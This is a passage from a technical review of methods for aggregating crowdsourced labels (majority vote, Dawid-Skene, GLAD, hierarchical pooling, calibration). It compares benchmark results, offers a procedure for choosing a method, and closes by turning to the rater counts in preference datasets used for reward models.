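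| Dataset | Classes | L | R | Spread | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Plain item response | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGenres | 10 | 4.2 | 67 | 24 | 0.6935 | 0.7714 | 0.7956 | 0.7857 |
| SentimentPolarity (film reviews) | 2 | 5.6 | 137 | 17 | 0.8891 | 0.9151 | 0.9184 | 0.9173 |
| Dopanim (animal photographs) | 15 | 5.0 | 2,603 | 15 | 0.8115 | 0.8429 | 0.8246 | 0.8455 |
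| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 2 | 10 | 34 | 12 | 0.9167 | 0.9291 | 0.9193 | 0.9305 |
| CIFAR10N (photographs) | 10 | 3.0 | 201 | 6 | 0.9116 | 0.9079 | 0.9116 | 0.9151 |
| CIFAR10H (photographs) | 10 | 51 | 200 | 6 | 0.9925 | 0.9929 | 0.9928 | 0.9925 |

On CIFAR10N, Dawid-Skene was less accurate than majority vote. The difference of 0.0037 is small, about 170 of the 45,000 photographs in the test, but its 95% confidence interval lies entirely below zero. For each rater, Dawid-Skene had to estimate the nine free probabilities in each row of a ten-class confusion matrix from about 18 photographs.

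The combined model gained about as much on CIFAR10N as Dawid-Skene lost. The plain model, which has item difficulty but no confusion patterns, only equalled majority vote, so the gain seems to come from the confusion patterns. Dawid-Skene has these too, but no priors to stabilize the estimates. This suggests that the raters' errors followed patterns and that Dawid-Skene estimated them too poorly to benefit. The comparison is imperfect because the combined model also assumes equally common classes and uses a different fitting method.

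Dopanim consists of photographs of animals that are easily mistaken for one another. It has the most classes of the six datasets, but only 20 people rated the photographs, about 2,600 each, which gives more than 150 ratings per row of each rater's confusion matrix. Dawid-Skene gained three points over majority vote, while the plain item response model gained just over one. A model that combined confusion patterns with difficulty scored only 0.3 points higher than Dawid-Skene.

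The MusicGenres result is harder to explain by counting parameters. Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by almost eight points, although the average rater gave only 67 ratings, fewer than one for each of the 90 free probabilities in a ten-class confusion matrix. Majority vote was unusually weak there, with 69.7% accuracy compared with 73.3% for the average rater, which can happen when poor raters supply many of the votes. When raters differ this much, even rough estimates of their reliability are useful.

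Simpler rater models still did better than Dawid-Skene on the music data. MACE, the model built around spammers, had the highest F1, at 0.7979. A vote weighted by each rater's agreement with the consensus scored 0.7958. The combined model scored between 0.7857 and 0.7937, depending on how many item parameters it had. The test had only 630 clips, so MACE's lead amounts to about three clips over the best version of the combined model and about 17 clips over Dawid-Skene.

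### Labels and probabilities can rank methods differently

Sending doubtful items to an expert, or training a classifier on soft labels, requires good probabilities as well as good labels. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With more than two classes, Wullschleger and colleagues add the squared distances over all classes, so scores are comparable only within a row of this table. "Vote shares" means using the fraction of votes for each answer as its probability.

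| Dataset | Majority label, stated as certain | Vote shares | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGenres | 0.597 | 0.475 | 0.392 | 0.433 | 0.383 |
| SentimentPolarity | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.076 | 0.069 | 0.073 |
| Dopanim | 0.374 | 0.303 | 0.260 | 0.309 | 0.268 |
| RTE | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.066 | 0.055 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR10N | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR10H | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

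GLAD has the best score on CIFAR10N, although its F1 of 0.9117 is practically the same as majority vote's. It gave nearly the same labels but better identified which were doubtful, as expected from how it uses item ease.

Dawid-Skene's probabilities on CIFAR10N were poor, and worse than simple vote shares. It got about 9.2% of the labels wrong. With that error rate, a method that gave every label it chose a probability of 1 would have a Brier score of twice the error rate, or about 0.184. Dawid-Skene's score was close to that, at 0.171, so it must have given very high probabilities to many of its wrong labels.

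Vote shares aren't reliable probabilities either. On RTE and CIFAR10H, which have many ratings per item, they did worse than treating the majority answer as certain. If eight of ten good raters agree, their answer is usually far more than 80% likely to be right.

### Comparing CIFAR10N with CIFAR10H

CIFAR10N and CIFAR10H come close to a natural experiment on the number of ratings per item, which is 3 in CIFAR10N and 51 in CIFAR10H. In both datasets, raters chose from the same ten classes and gave about 200 ratings each, or about 2.2 ratings per confusion-matrix parameter. Dawid-Skene did worse than majority vote on CIFAR10N and matched it on CIFAR10H.

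This suggests that the number of ratings per parameter can't predict on its own whether Dawid-Skene will work. A large L should help for two reasons. With 51 votes, the inferred labels are nearly all correct, so the model can estimate raters' error rates almost as if the true labels were known. And if its estimate for one rater is wrong, the other 50 votes limit the effect on the inferred label.

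Accuracy on CIFAR10H, however, was too high for the comparison to show much. Majority vote got fewer than 70 of 9,000 photographs wrong, and Dawid-Skene had a lead of 0.0004 in accuracy, or about four photographs. With 51 raters who are right 95% of the time, almost any reasonable weights would have produced the same labels.

The crowds also differed. CIFAR10N raters averaged 82% accuracy. Every CIFAR10H rater gave exactly 200 ratings, whereas CIFAR10N raters gave a mean of 201 with a standard deviation of 329, so many of them gave far too few to estimate a confusion matrix.

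A fairer test would keep about 150 of the 2,571 CIFAR10H raters, chosen at random. That would reduce L, the number of ratings per image, to about 3 while leaving R, the number of ratings per rater, at 200. Dropping individual ratings at random to reach the same L would also reduce R to about 12.

### The case that elaborate models seldom help

In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) argue that elaborate methods beat simple baselines only when items have three or fewer ratings or raters are unreliable. They say that real projects usually collect at least five ratings per item from screened workers, and that most models do worse than majority vote in that setting.

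Their own results are more favorable to the models. Of the nine existing methods they tested on 19 datasets, seven had a higher average accuracy than majority vote. Majority vote averaged 82.0%, GLAD and Dawid-Skene both averaged 83.1%, and Bayesian classifier combination averaged 83.5%.

The methods performed inconsistently against majority vote. Li and colleagues used a test that ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between a method and majority vote, then adds up the ranks of those where the method lost. The total would be about 95 if neither were better. It was 71 for Dawid-Skene, which could easily be chance, and 47 for GLAD, which is significant at the 5% level. A weighted vote they designed, which pulls each rater's estimated error rate towards a common value, had a total of 38 or 39, depending on its settings.

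Even these results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 19 datasets aren't independent. Three use the same set of items, and several others are re-ratings or subsets of one another. Only one, the product data, has three or fewer ratings per item, so the benchmark can hardly test what happens at low L. The 19 also include the music and film-review sets that Wullschleger and colleagues used and three of the sets from Zheng and colleagues, so agreement between these benchmarks isn't independent confirmation.

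Li and colleagues more usefully list where confusion matrices did better and worse than models with one parameter per rater. The last two columns add the number of ratings per free parameter and the outcome.

| Task | Classes | L | R | Ratings per parameter | Confusion matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces | 4 | 9.0 | 194 | 16 | did well |
| Ducks in bird photographs | 2 | 39 | 108 | 54 | did well |
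| Quality of retrieved documents | 2 | 4.6 | 116 | 58 | did well |
| Sentiment of weather tweets | 5 | 5.8 | 290 | 15 | did badly |
| Facts about public figures | 3 | 5.0 | 3,771 | 629 | did badly |
| Music genres | 10 | 4.2 | 67 | 0.7 | did badly |
| Links between names and web addresses | 2 | 10 | 261 | 131 | did badly |

The number of ratings per parameter doesn't separate the successes from the failures. The faces and the weather tweets have nearly the same ratio but opposite results, and the data on public figures have by far the highest ratio. Li and colleagues say that raters in the successful cases behaved very differently from one class to another, which gave the matrix differences to capture. They attribute the failures to too little data overall or to rare classes. A rater with 3,771 ratings would still have judged only about 38 items from a class that made up 1% of the total.

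Average accuracy hides how well a method finds rare classes, which may be the ones the user cares about. Singer and colleagues report that on 33 real datasets, their model with separate abilities for each class found a larger share of the rarest class than the other methods did, but its balanced accuracy was only competitive with theirs.

### Simulated raters favour the models

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) uses simulated raters who decide whether a product name from a receipt belongs in a given category, such as milk or bread. Dawid-Skene recovered the correct labels markedly better than majority vote, and a text classifier trained on Dawid-Skene's labels was also more accurate. A simpler weighting scheme barely improved on majority vote.

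The simpler scheme starts each rater at weight 1, adds 0.1 whenever the rater agrees with the consensus, and subtracts 0.1 otherwise, keeping the weight between 0 and 2. A rater who agrees 60% of the time gains 0.02 per item on average and reaches the upper limit after about 50 items. One who agrees 95% of the time reaches the same limit sooner, and the two end up with nearly the same weight, although log-odds weights for those accuracies would differ by a factor of seven. The scheme's failure is therefore weak evidence against weighted voting in general.

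Dawid-Skene's success in a simulation is weaker evidence than a success on real data would be, because simulated raters normally have fixed error rates and make their mistakes independently, as the model assumes. The task also had only two classes, so the model had only two parameters per rater.

Sheshadri and Lease directly tested how much simulation overstates the models' accuracy. They kept their seven yes-or-no datasets, including who rated which item, but replaced the ratings with simulated ones. Each rater was assigned a random probability of answering correctly. They chose the average accuracy and kept the spread between raters as wide as in the real data. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

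| Method | Real ratings | Simulated, average rater 65% | Simulated, 75% | Simulated, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.2 | 67.2 | 82.4 | 93.6 |
| One-coin | 77.2 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| Dawid-Skene | 82.2 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 99.1 |

With simulated ratings, Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote grew from 3 points to as much as 18. The one-coin model, which Sheshadri and Lease used to generate the ratings, went from losing to winning at every level shown. They warn that the larger differences may be an artefact. But the simulation did expose a real weakness in Dawid-Skene. When the average rater was right only 55% of the time, it got about 45% of the labels right, the same as majority vote, because it had no useful consensus to build on.

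### What separates the wins from the losses

A low L leaves majority vote with more mistakes for a model to correct, but it also gives the model less evidence to correct them with. The first effect was stronger on the product data and the second was stronger on CIFAR10N, though both datasets had three ratings per item.

The number of classes explains part of that contrast. The average product rater judged about 18 true matches, and the average CIFAR10N rater judged about 18 photographs of each class. Those 18 ratings are used to estimate one free probability in a row of a two-class matrix, but nine in a row of a ten-class matrix. With so few parameters and 142 ratings per rater, the product data should also easily clear the threshold of Karger and colleagues. Dopanim has even more classes than CIFAR10N, but its raters gave more than ten times as many ratings each.

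How much the raters differ in accuracy seems to matter at least as much. In the six datasets of Wullschleger and colleagues, Dawid-Skene's gain over majority vote was largest on the music data, at almost eight points, where rater accuracies had the widest spread. The gain was between one and three points on the three datasets with intermediate spreads, and close to zero on the two with the narrowest. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, and some of the spread is due to chance, since a rater with few ratings can easily look very good or very bad.

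An experiment on Dopanim supports the same conclusion while holding the items and the amount of data fixed. Wullschleger and colleagues replaced the labels of up to half of the raters with random ones. The models' advantage over majority vote grew with the number of random raters. Dawid-Skene was generally ahead of their combined models when few raters were random and behind when many were. These results support Li and colleagues' view that models are worth using when raters are unreliable.

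Most rows in the table below rest on a single dataset, so they are better read as precedents than as rules.

| Conditions | Evidence | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per item, rare positive class | Thinned product data, Zheng and colleagues | Keeping the rating as given was safer than a Bayesian confusion-matrix model, which found no positives |
| L = 3, 2 classes, R = 142, raters much better on one class | Product data, Zheng and colleagues | Dawid-Skene and its versions with priors |
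| L = 3, 10 classes, R = 201, similar raters | CIFAR10N, Wullschleger and colleagues | Confusion patterns with priors for labels, GLAD for probabilities; Dawid-Skene lost to majority vote |
| L = 4, 10 classes, R = 67, very uneven raters | MusicGenres, Wullschleger and colleagues | MACE and models with one ability per rater, narrowly |
| L = 5, 4 classes, R = 129, weak raters | Relevance data, Zheng and colleagues | Dawid-Skene, especially with priors; the one-coin model lost to majority vote |
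| L = 5, 15 easily confused classes, R = 2,603 | Dopanim, Wullschleger and colleagues | Confusion matrices, with or without item difficulty |
| L = 10, 2 classes, majority vote already 94% accurate | Order of events, Sheshadri and Lease | Majority vote, since no model improved on it |
| L = 23, 2 classes, R = 15, only 100 items | Spam judgements, Sheshadri and Lease | Majority vote, since no model improved on it |
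| L = 51, accurate raters | CIFAR10H, Wullschleger and colleagues | Practically a tie |
| L = 10, numeric scores | Emotion in texts, Zheng and colleagues | The plain mean |
| Ratings simulated with fixed, independent error rates | Regenerated ratings, Sheshadri and Lease | Rater models, by more than on real ratings |

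## Choosing how far to pool raters, and checking the choice

An analyst who doubts that the data can support Dawid-Skene can choose a model between it and majority vote. Majority vote gives the most probable answer when all raters are equally accurate and better than guessing, their mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers, and the classes are equally common. Dawid-Skene assumes that one rater's record gives no information about any other rater. Most crowds lie somewhere in between. If 99 raters are right about 70% of the time, we should expect something similar of the hundredth. Pooling builds that expectation into the model by pulling each rater's estimates towards a shared value.

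### Between majority vote and Dawid-Skene

The model closest to majority vote uses one confusion matrix for the whole crowd, so it assigns every rater the same error rates. It can still overrule a majority. Suppose every rater in a product-matching task recognises half of the true matches and calls only 1% of other pairs a match. A "yes" is then 50 times as likely for a match as for any other pair, while a "no" is about half as likely. With one yes and two noes, the odds of a match are about 13 to 1 if matches and non-matches are equally common, or 1.8 to 1 if only one pair in eight is a match.

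One accuracy per rater separates good raters from bad ones but ignores which mistakes they make.

A prior on each rater's confusion matrix covers the rest of the range. Write m(k, l) for the typical rater's chance of answering l when the truth is k, and s for the strength of the prior, measured in ratings. If a rater judged n items of class k and answered l on c of them, the pooled estimate is

θ(k, l) = (s × m(k, l) + c)/(s + n).

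With s = 0 this is the Dawid-Skene estimate, and as s grows, each rater's matrix approaches the typical one. If a rater judged six terriers and never called one a hound, but the typical rater makes that mistake 10% of the time, then with s = 10 the rater's estimated rate for that mistake is 1/16, or about 6%, instead of zero.

### Five right out of five

The arithmetic is simplest with one accuracy per rater. A Beta distribution is a common choice of prior for a quantity between 0 and 1. Beta(7,3) has a mean of 0.7 and has the same effect as ten earlier items, of which the rater got seven right:

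pooled accuracy = (7 + number right)/(10 + number judged).

A rater with five right out of five therefore gets 12/15 = 0.80 instead of 1.00. Software that reports the peak of the distribution instead of its mean gives 11/13, or 0.85. The table shows how the prior changes the log-odds weights.

| Record on gold items | Raw accuracy | Raw weight | Pooled accuracy | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
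| None yet | – | – | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5 right out of 5 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 2 right out of 5 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 45 right out of 50 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 450 right out of 500 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 2.15 |

Without the prior, five lucky answers would let this rater overrule everyone else on every item. With the prior, the rater's vote weight is 1.39, less than the combined 1.69 of two newcomers. A rater needs ten right answers in a row to outvote two newcomers. The prior also keeps the votes of the rater who got two out of five from counting in reverse.

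The benefit shows up in the two earlier panels of three raters with ten gold items each. When all three raters are 70% accurate, majority vote scores 78.4%. Weights calculated after adding one right and one wrong answer to each rater's gold results score 72%, while Beta(7,3) weights score about 76%, which removes about two-thirds of the loss. When the raters are 90%, 60% and 60% accurate, majority vote scores 79.2%, the add-one weights score 87%, and the Beta(7,3) weights score about 86%, giving up only about a point of the gain. The prior was well centred for both panels, since each averages 70% accuracy.

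The prior's centre matters as much as its strength. Adding one right and one wrong answer to each rater's record is the same as using a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely. A newcomer then has an estimated accuracy of 50% and a vote with zero weight, so a rater with a single right answer can outvote any number of newcomers. In a confusion matrix with ten classes, the corresponding flat prior adds one rating to each cell of a row, so a rater who is right on all 18 items of a class gets an estimated accuracy of only 19/28, or 68%. Flat priors pull estimates towards guessing, which makes them less cautious than they look. Majority vote, the usual fallback when there are no records, instead gives every rater the same positive weight.

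Passonneau and Carpenter added only a fraction of a rating to each cell, which prevents zeros but does little else for a rater with few ratings.

### Learning the strength of the prior from the crowd

A hierarchical model estimates the crowd's average accuracy and spread along with each rater's accuracy. For example, if 100 raters each judge 20 gold items and average 70% correct, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or 0.10. If the observed standard deviation is 0.13, their true accuracies must vary with a standard deviation of about 0.08. A Beta(21,9) prior has that spread, and under it a rater who gets five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 0.74 and a weight of 1.06. If the observed standard deviation is 0.10, chance explains all the variation, and every rater should get the same weight.

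It is hard to estimate how much raters vary from a small crowd. With ten raters instead of 100, the 0.13 would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the data couldn't distinguish a varied crowd from a uniform one. The result would then depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions about the spread.

Li and colleagues use a simpler method in their weighted vote. They give each rater an imaginary history of *a* items with *b* mistakes, so a rater who judged *R* real items gets the weight (*a* + *R*)/(*b* + mistakes). They set the ratio *b*/*a* from how often the ratings depart from the vote shares. On yes-or-no items this measure can't exceed 25%, however bad the raters are, because the raters' own votes determine the shares, so Li and colleagues double it. Any prior set from agreement with the majority will be too optimistic in the same way.

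### How pooled and unpooled models compare

In 2018, Paun and colleagues made the most direct comparison of models along this range, fitting six models to four language datasets and comparing them with majority vote. Three of the datasets, WSD, RTE and TEMP, have ten ratings per item and a median of 16 to 20 ratings per rater. Raters judged which sense of a word a sentence uses in WSD, whether one text implies another in RTE, and which of two events came first in TEMP. The fourth dataset comes from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players say, for instance, whether a phrase refers to something the text has already mentioned. It has 5,892 items, four classes, and an average of seven ratings per item. Its 294 players gave an average of 147 ratings each, but the median player gave 13 and the busiest gave 3,395.

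The held-out columns measure how well each model predicted ratings it was not fitted to. Each value is the log probability per item that the model assigned to those ratings, so values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Pooling of raters | RTE, accuracy | Phrase Detectives, accuracy | WSD, held-out | RTE, held-out | Phrase Detectives, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | complete | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
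| One shared confusion matrix | complete | 0.89 | 0.87 | −0.75 | −5.93 | −4.67 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | partial | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.63 | −4.71 | −3.02 |
| Hierarchical, with item difficulty | partial | 0.93 | – | −0.59 | −4.79 | – |
| MACE | none | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.70 | −4.86 | −3.52 |
| Dawid-Skene with flat priors | none | 0.92 | 0.94 | −1.19 | −4.98 | −2.99 |

On RTE, every model that let raters differ beat majority vote by two or three points. On TEMP, all the methods had an accuracy of 0.94. The Phrase Detectives data were too sparse to fit the models that include item difficulty.

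On WSD, all the methods had an accuracy of 0.99, but Dawid-Skene predicted held-out ratings worse than a single shared matrix. Dawid-Skene gave a typical held-out rating a probability of about 89%, compared with 94% for the hierarchical version. Paun and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The flat priors probably contributed, because they pull the estimates for each rater towards random guessing, and these raters were all more than 95% accurate.

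Hierarchical Dawid-Skene did well on the three smaller datasets but was five points less accurate than the unpooled version on Phrase Detectives. Paun and colleagues explain that a few excellent players gave most of the ratings there, and many much weaker players gave the rest. Their model assumed that raters cluster around a single average, but hardly any players in that game were close to the average.

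### When the prior misleads

A few adversarial raters, who usually give the wrong answer, can cause the same trouble. Suppose 95 raters have accuracy 0.7 and five have accuracy 0.1. Complete pooling would be right for the 95 alone, since they don't differ. Adding the five gives the crowd a mean accuracy of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and a Beta prior with that mean and spread counts for only about 12 items. This weakens the pooling for the 95 ordinary raters, who now get different weights by chance. The prior also overestimates the adversaries' accuracy. One who got three out of 30 gold items right has an estimated accuracy of 0.26 and a weight of −1.04, less than half the size of the correct −2.20.

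Some priors rule out adversaries entirely. In the weighted vote of Li and colleagues, b is never larger than a, so even a rater who is always wrong keeps a weight of at least 1. They accept this because platforms usually screen out such raters. Passonneau and Carpenter found no adversaries in their own datasets, and they warn that Dawid-Skene can't separate truth from lies if there are too many adversaries.

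Community models replace the single average with several groups of similar raters. Li and colleagues describe one by Venanzi and colleagues (2014), which has a fixed number of groups and a confusion matrix for each. With five classes and four groups, the model has 83 parameters, including the group sizes, whereas a separate matrix for each of 100 raters would require 2,000. A later version by Moreno and colleagues (2015) also lets each rater's matrix differ from the group's.

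If an analyst knows that 95% of raters have accuracy 0.7 and 5% are adversaries with accuracy 0.1, a short record is often enough to tell which group a rater belongs to. A rater with no right answers out of five is an adversary with probability 93%, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.14 and a weight of −1.79. A Beta(7,3) prior would give the same rater an expected accuracy of 0.47 and a weight close to zero. A rater with five right answers out of five stays at 0.70, because the model has no group for experts. This estimate is correct for this crowd, but in a crowd with experts the same model would give them too little weight, so the number of groups matters.

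### Aggregators trained on simulated crowds

A newer approach pools across datasets. In *Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, CrowdFM, on a large number of simulated crowds. The network labels a new ratings table without further fitting. It estimates no new parameters, so it can't overfit the table in the usual sense, but the simulated crowds act as its prior. Liu and colleagues report that on 22 real benchmarks it matched or beat methods fitted to each dataset. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, it averaged 83.4%, compared with 81.8% for majority vote and 83.0% for Dawid-Skene, and it beat majority vote on 21 of the 22 benchmarks.

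Singer and colleagues got less encouraging results from CrowdFM. On their 16 yes-or-no datasets, its balanced accuracy was 81.7%, just above majority vote's 80.9% and below Dawid-Skene's 84.4%. On datasets with fewer than five ratings per item, CrowdFM did slightly worse than majority vote for yes-or-no tasks but better for tasks with more classes.

The product data suggest one reason. On those data, CrowdFM's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.77, the same as majority vote's, while Dawid-Skene's was 0.84. According to Papernotes, each rater in CrowdFM's simulated crowds has a single ability and spreads mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, so the network was never trained on raters who are better at one class than the other.

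### What outside information adds

Gold items can measure raters, correct a model's probabilities and test one method against another. The items used to fit a method shouldn't also be used to test it. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues used raters' scores on gold items only as starting values for EM.

Singer and colleagues instead estimated raters' accuracies and confusion matrices from gold items and kept them fixed. When classes were balanced, a vote with gold-based weights found the smallest class about as well as or better than their own model, which uses no gold items. As the classes became more unequal, the gold-based methods fell behind, which Singer and colleagues attribute to their model's use of difficulties for each class. The gold-based methods were also hampered by having few gold answers for small classes, since a class that makes up 5% of items supplies only about one in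 20 of a rater's gold answers.

Correcting probabilities takes far less data because it can require fitting only one parameter. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) used temperature scaling in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. This method raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. With T = 2, probabilities of 99% and 1% become 91% and 9%. The order of the probabilities never changes, so the labels stay the same. The analyst chooses the T that makes the true answers to the gold items most probable.

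They measured calibration by the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy. These are the averages over 39 datasets with human raters:

| Method | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (vote shares) | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Vote shares were too cautious, while the other methods were too confident. Scaling with a single temperature helped the models much more than it helped vote shares. Even without scaling, confidence can be useful for ranking items. Paun and colleagues found that setting aside the least certain items raised accuracy for every model on the datasets where there was room for improvement.

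Item features, such as the words of a text, can supply evidence when ratings are scarce. Suppose three raters are each 70% accurate, a classifier is 80% accurate, and all four make mistakes independently. The best rule is to use the raters' label when all three agree and the classifier's label when they split. This rule is right 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for majority vote, and requires no estimates for individual raters. A classifier trained on the same raters' votes will share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

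Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* describes software that combines a trained classifier with the ratings in this way. Cleanlab, which makes the software, claims that its labels are more accurate than those of majority vote, Dawid-Skene or GLAD. The method in *TLLC*, by Wenjun Zhang and others, uses features to fill in the ratings that each rater didn't give. These filled-in ratings are predictions, so an analyst shouldn't count them toward L or R. Paun and colleagues caution that a bad model of the features will bias the other estimates too.

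An analyst can include a rater's history on earlier projects in the prior. If the rater got 180 of 200 similar items right, the analyst might count each old item as a tenth of a new one, because the task has changed. That adds 18 right and two wrong answers to Beta(7,3), giving Beta(25,5) and an expected accuracy of 0.83 before the new project begins.

### Count ratings and overlap first

The first check, which needs no model, is to list L for every item, R for every rater and the number of items that each pair of raters shares. Averages hide raters with short records, as they would in Phrase Detectives, where a quarter of the players gave four ratings or fewer. It is also useful to calculate the share of all ratings that come from such raters, because there is little data for estimating the weights of those ratings.

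The check fails if that share is large, or if R is below Karger and colleagues' threshold for the crowd's likely accuracy. It also fails if the raters form groups with no items in common. For example, if a day shift and a night shift label separate batches, the shift with the harder batch can look less skilled.

### Predict ratings the model hasn't seen

Next, the analyst hides some ratings, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. Paun and colleagues divided each rater's ratings into five parts and hid one part at a time, so the model always had some ratings from each rater whose hidden ratings it predicted. If the richer model predicts hidden ratings worse than a pooled model does, as Dawid-Skene did on WSD, some of its parameters are fitting noise.

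Fit to the visible ratings can't show this. The one-coin model is a special case of Dawid-Skene, so the best-fitting Dawid-Skene solution always fits at least as well, even if its extra parameters capture only noise. Counting how often the labels disagree with the visible votes doesn't help either, because no other labels can disagree with fewer votes than the majority-vote labels do.

Izbicki and Stern (2013), in *Learning with many experts*, worked out when disagreement with hidden ratings can rank models by their true error. Let e be the average rater's error rate and r the model's. On yes-or-no items, a hidden rating disagrees with the model's label when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are unrelated, this happens with probability

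e + (1 − 2e)r.

The rate of disagreement with hidden ratings increases with the model's error rate r as long as the average rater beats a coin toss, so the model that disagrees less is more accurate. In the simulations, the method with the least disagreement also had the lowest true error rate. The differences can be small, though. If the average rater is wrong 30% of the time (e = 0.3), models that are wrong 10% and 20% of the time disagree with 34% and 38% of hidden ratings. With e = 0.4, they disagree with 42% and 44%.

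Shared mistakes break the rule. Suppose 10% of items are trick questions on which 80% of raters give the same wrong answer. A model that gets these items right disagrees with 80% of the hidden ratings on them, and a model that gets them wrong disagrees with 20%. If the models are otherwise identical, the better one looks six percentage points worse. Good predictions of ratings can therefore come with wrong truths. On Phrase Detectives, hierarchical Dawid-Skene predicted hidden ratings better than MACE but was four points less accurate on the labels. (The prediction test left out players with fewer than five ratings.)

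### Simulate a crowd with known answers

The kind of simulation that reveals overfitted difficulties can also show how much accuracy any richer model loses on a particular table. The analyst draws a true label for each item from the estimated class shares, then again uses the simpler model to simulate a rating for every filled cell of the real table. The analyst labels the simulated table with both majority vote and the richer model, and compares the results with the simulated true labels. Averaging over a few hundred repeats reduces the effect of chance.

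This simulation is worth running twice. The first run should use identical raters and equally common classes. No method can beat majority vote under those conditions, so any shortfall comes from estimating the richer model's extra parameters. The second should use raters who differ as much as the pooled estimates suggest, because unpooled estimates would exaggerate the differences and make the richer model look better than it is. If the richer model still fails to beat majority vote, the table is too sparse for it. Beating majority vote is weaker evidence in the model's favour, because simulated ratings favour the models, as Sheshadri and Lease found.

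### Refit from several starting points

Izbicki and Stern ran their version of EM from 30 random starts because EM can stop at a local maximum. Each solution has a mirror image in which all the estimated true labels are reversed, and they kept whichever of the two agreed more with majority vote. Li and colleagues started only from majority vote and acknowledge that their algorithm sometimes missed the solution with the highest likelihood.

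When analysts fit a model by random sampling, they run several independent chains and check that the chains reach the same averages and spreads. Paun and colleagues used four chains. The class names can also differ between chains, so that one chain's class 1 is another's class 2. Paun and colleagues matched the names using a small random sample of gold items, such as five per class.

If several solutions fit the ratings almost equally well but label many items differently, the ratings don't determine those labels. Whichever solution the software returns will then look more certain than it should. Pooling raters more usually reduces the number of such solutions.

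### Compare methods on gold items

The analyst needs known answers to determine which method labels more items correctly. The analyst should choose the measure before comparing methods, because different measures can favour different methods. On the product data, the model that Singer and colleagues designed for rare classes found more of the true matches than Dawid-Skene (83% against 64%) but had a lower average F1 (0.71 against 0.84).

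Both methods label the same items, so only the items on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 200 yes-or-no gold items, and the richer model is right on 13 of those and majority vote on seven. The richer model leads by 6/200, or three percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(wins + losses − (wins − losses)²/n)/n,

where n is the number of gold items. Here it is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points. A lead like this could easily be luck. With 800 gold items and the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.8 to 5.2. For measures such as F1, the analyst can get an interval by the bootstrap, which recalculates the difference on many samples drawn with replacement from the gold items.

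Comparing two methods can often take far fewer expert answers if experts label only the items on which the methods disagree. If the methods disagree on 150 items out of 5,000, 150 expert answers give the exact difference in accuracy over the whole project. Those answers also supply correct labels for the disputed items.

### A procedure for choosing

The numbers below are rough guides based on the calculations in this section and earlier ones.

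1. Decide whether each item has one correct answer. If it doesn't, none of these models fits the task. *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (2021) describes an open library that includes Dawid-Skene and GLAD, and it offers methods based on pairwise comparisons for subjective questions.
2. Choose the measure of success. Draw gold items at random from the project and reserve some of them for the final comparison.
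3. Run majority vote and count L, R and overlap. If there is one rating per item, or if most ratings come from people with fewer than ten, keep majority vote. Spend any extra money on longer batches per rater, or on gold items.
4. Otherwise, fit one accuracy per rater with a prior centred on the crowd's average. If the raters' scores vary no more than chance would make them, go back to majority vote.
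5. Look at which mistakes raters make. If they concentrate on particular pairs of classes, add a shared confusion matrix and then let individual raters depart from it under a hierarchical prior. Use a separate matrix with little pooling only for raters with dozens of ratings in every row.
6. Plot the estimated accuracies of raters with long records. If they form two or more clusters, use a community model or reduce the pooling.
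7. Add item difficulty only if items have ten or more ratings, or if the main purpose is to find doubtful items.
8. Run the held-out, simulation and restart checks. If the model fails one, return to the next simpler model and run them again.
9. Compare the surviving model with majority vote on the reserved gold items, or have experts answer the disputed ones. If the interval for the difference includes zero, use majority vote.
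10. If anyone will act on the probabilities, fit a temperature on gold items and measure calibration on others.

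## Preference data for reward models

Developers of language models usually use comparisons to judge which answers are better. A rater reads a prompt with two answers and picks the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In preference data, an item is a pair of answers, and the latent truth is which one is better.

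With two classes, even a full confusion matrix has only two free parameters per rater. The more serious problem is that many preference datasets have a single rating for each pair.

### Ratings per pair and per rater

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (2022) | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | mean 1,473 |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | median 19 |
| MultiPref (2024) | 10,461 | 227 | 4 | mean 184 |
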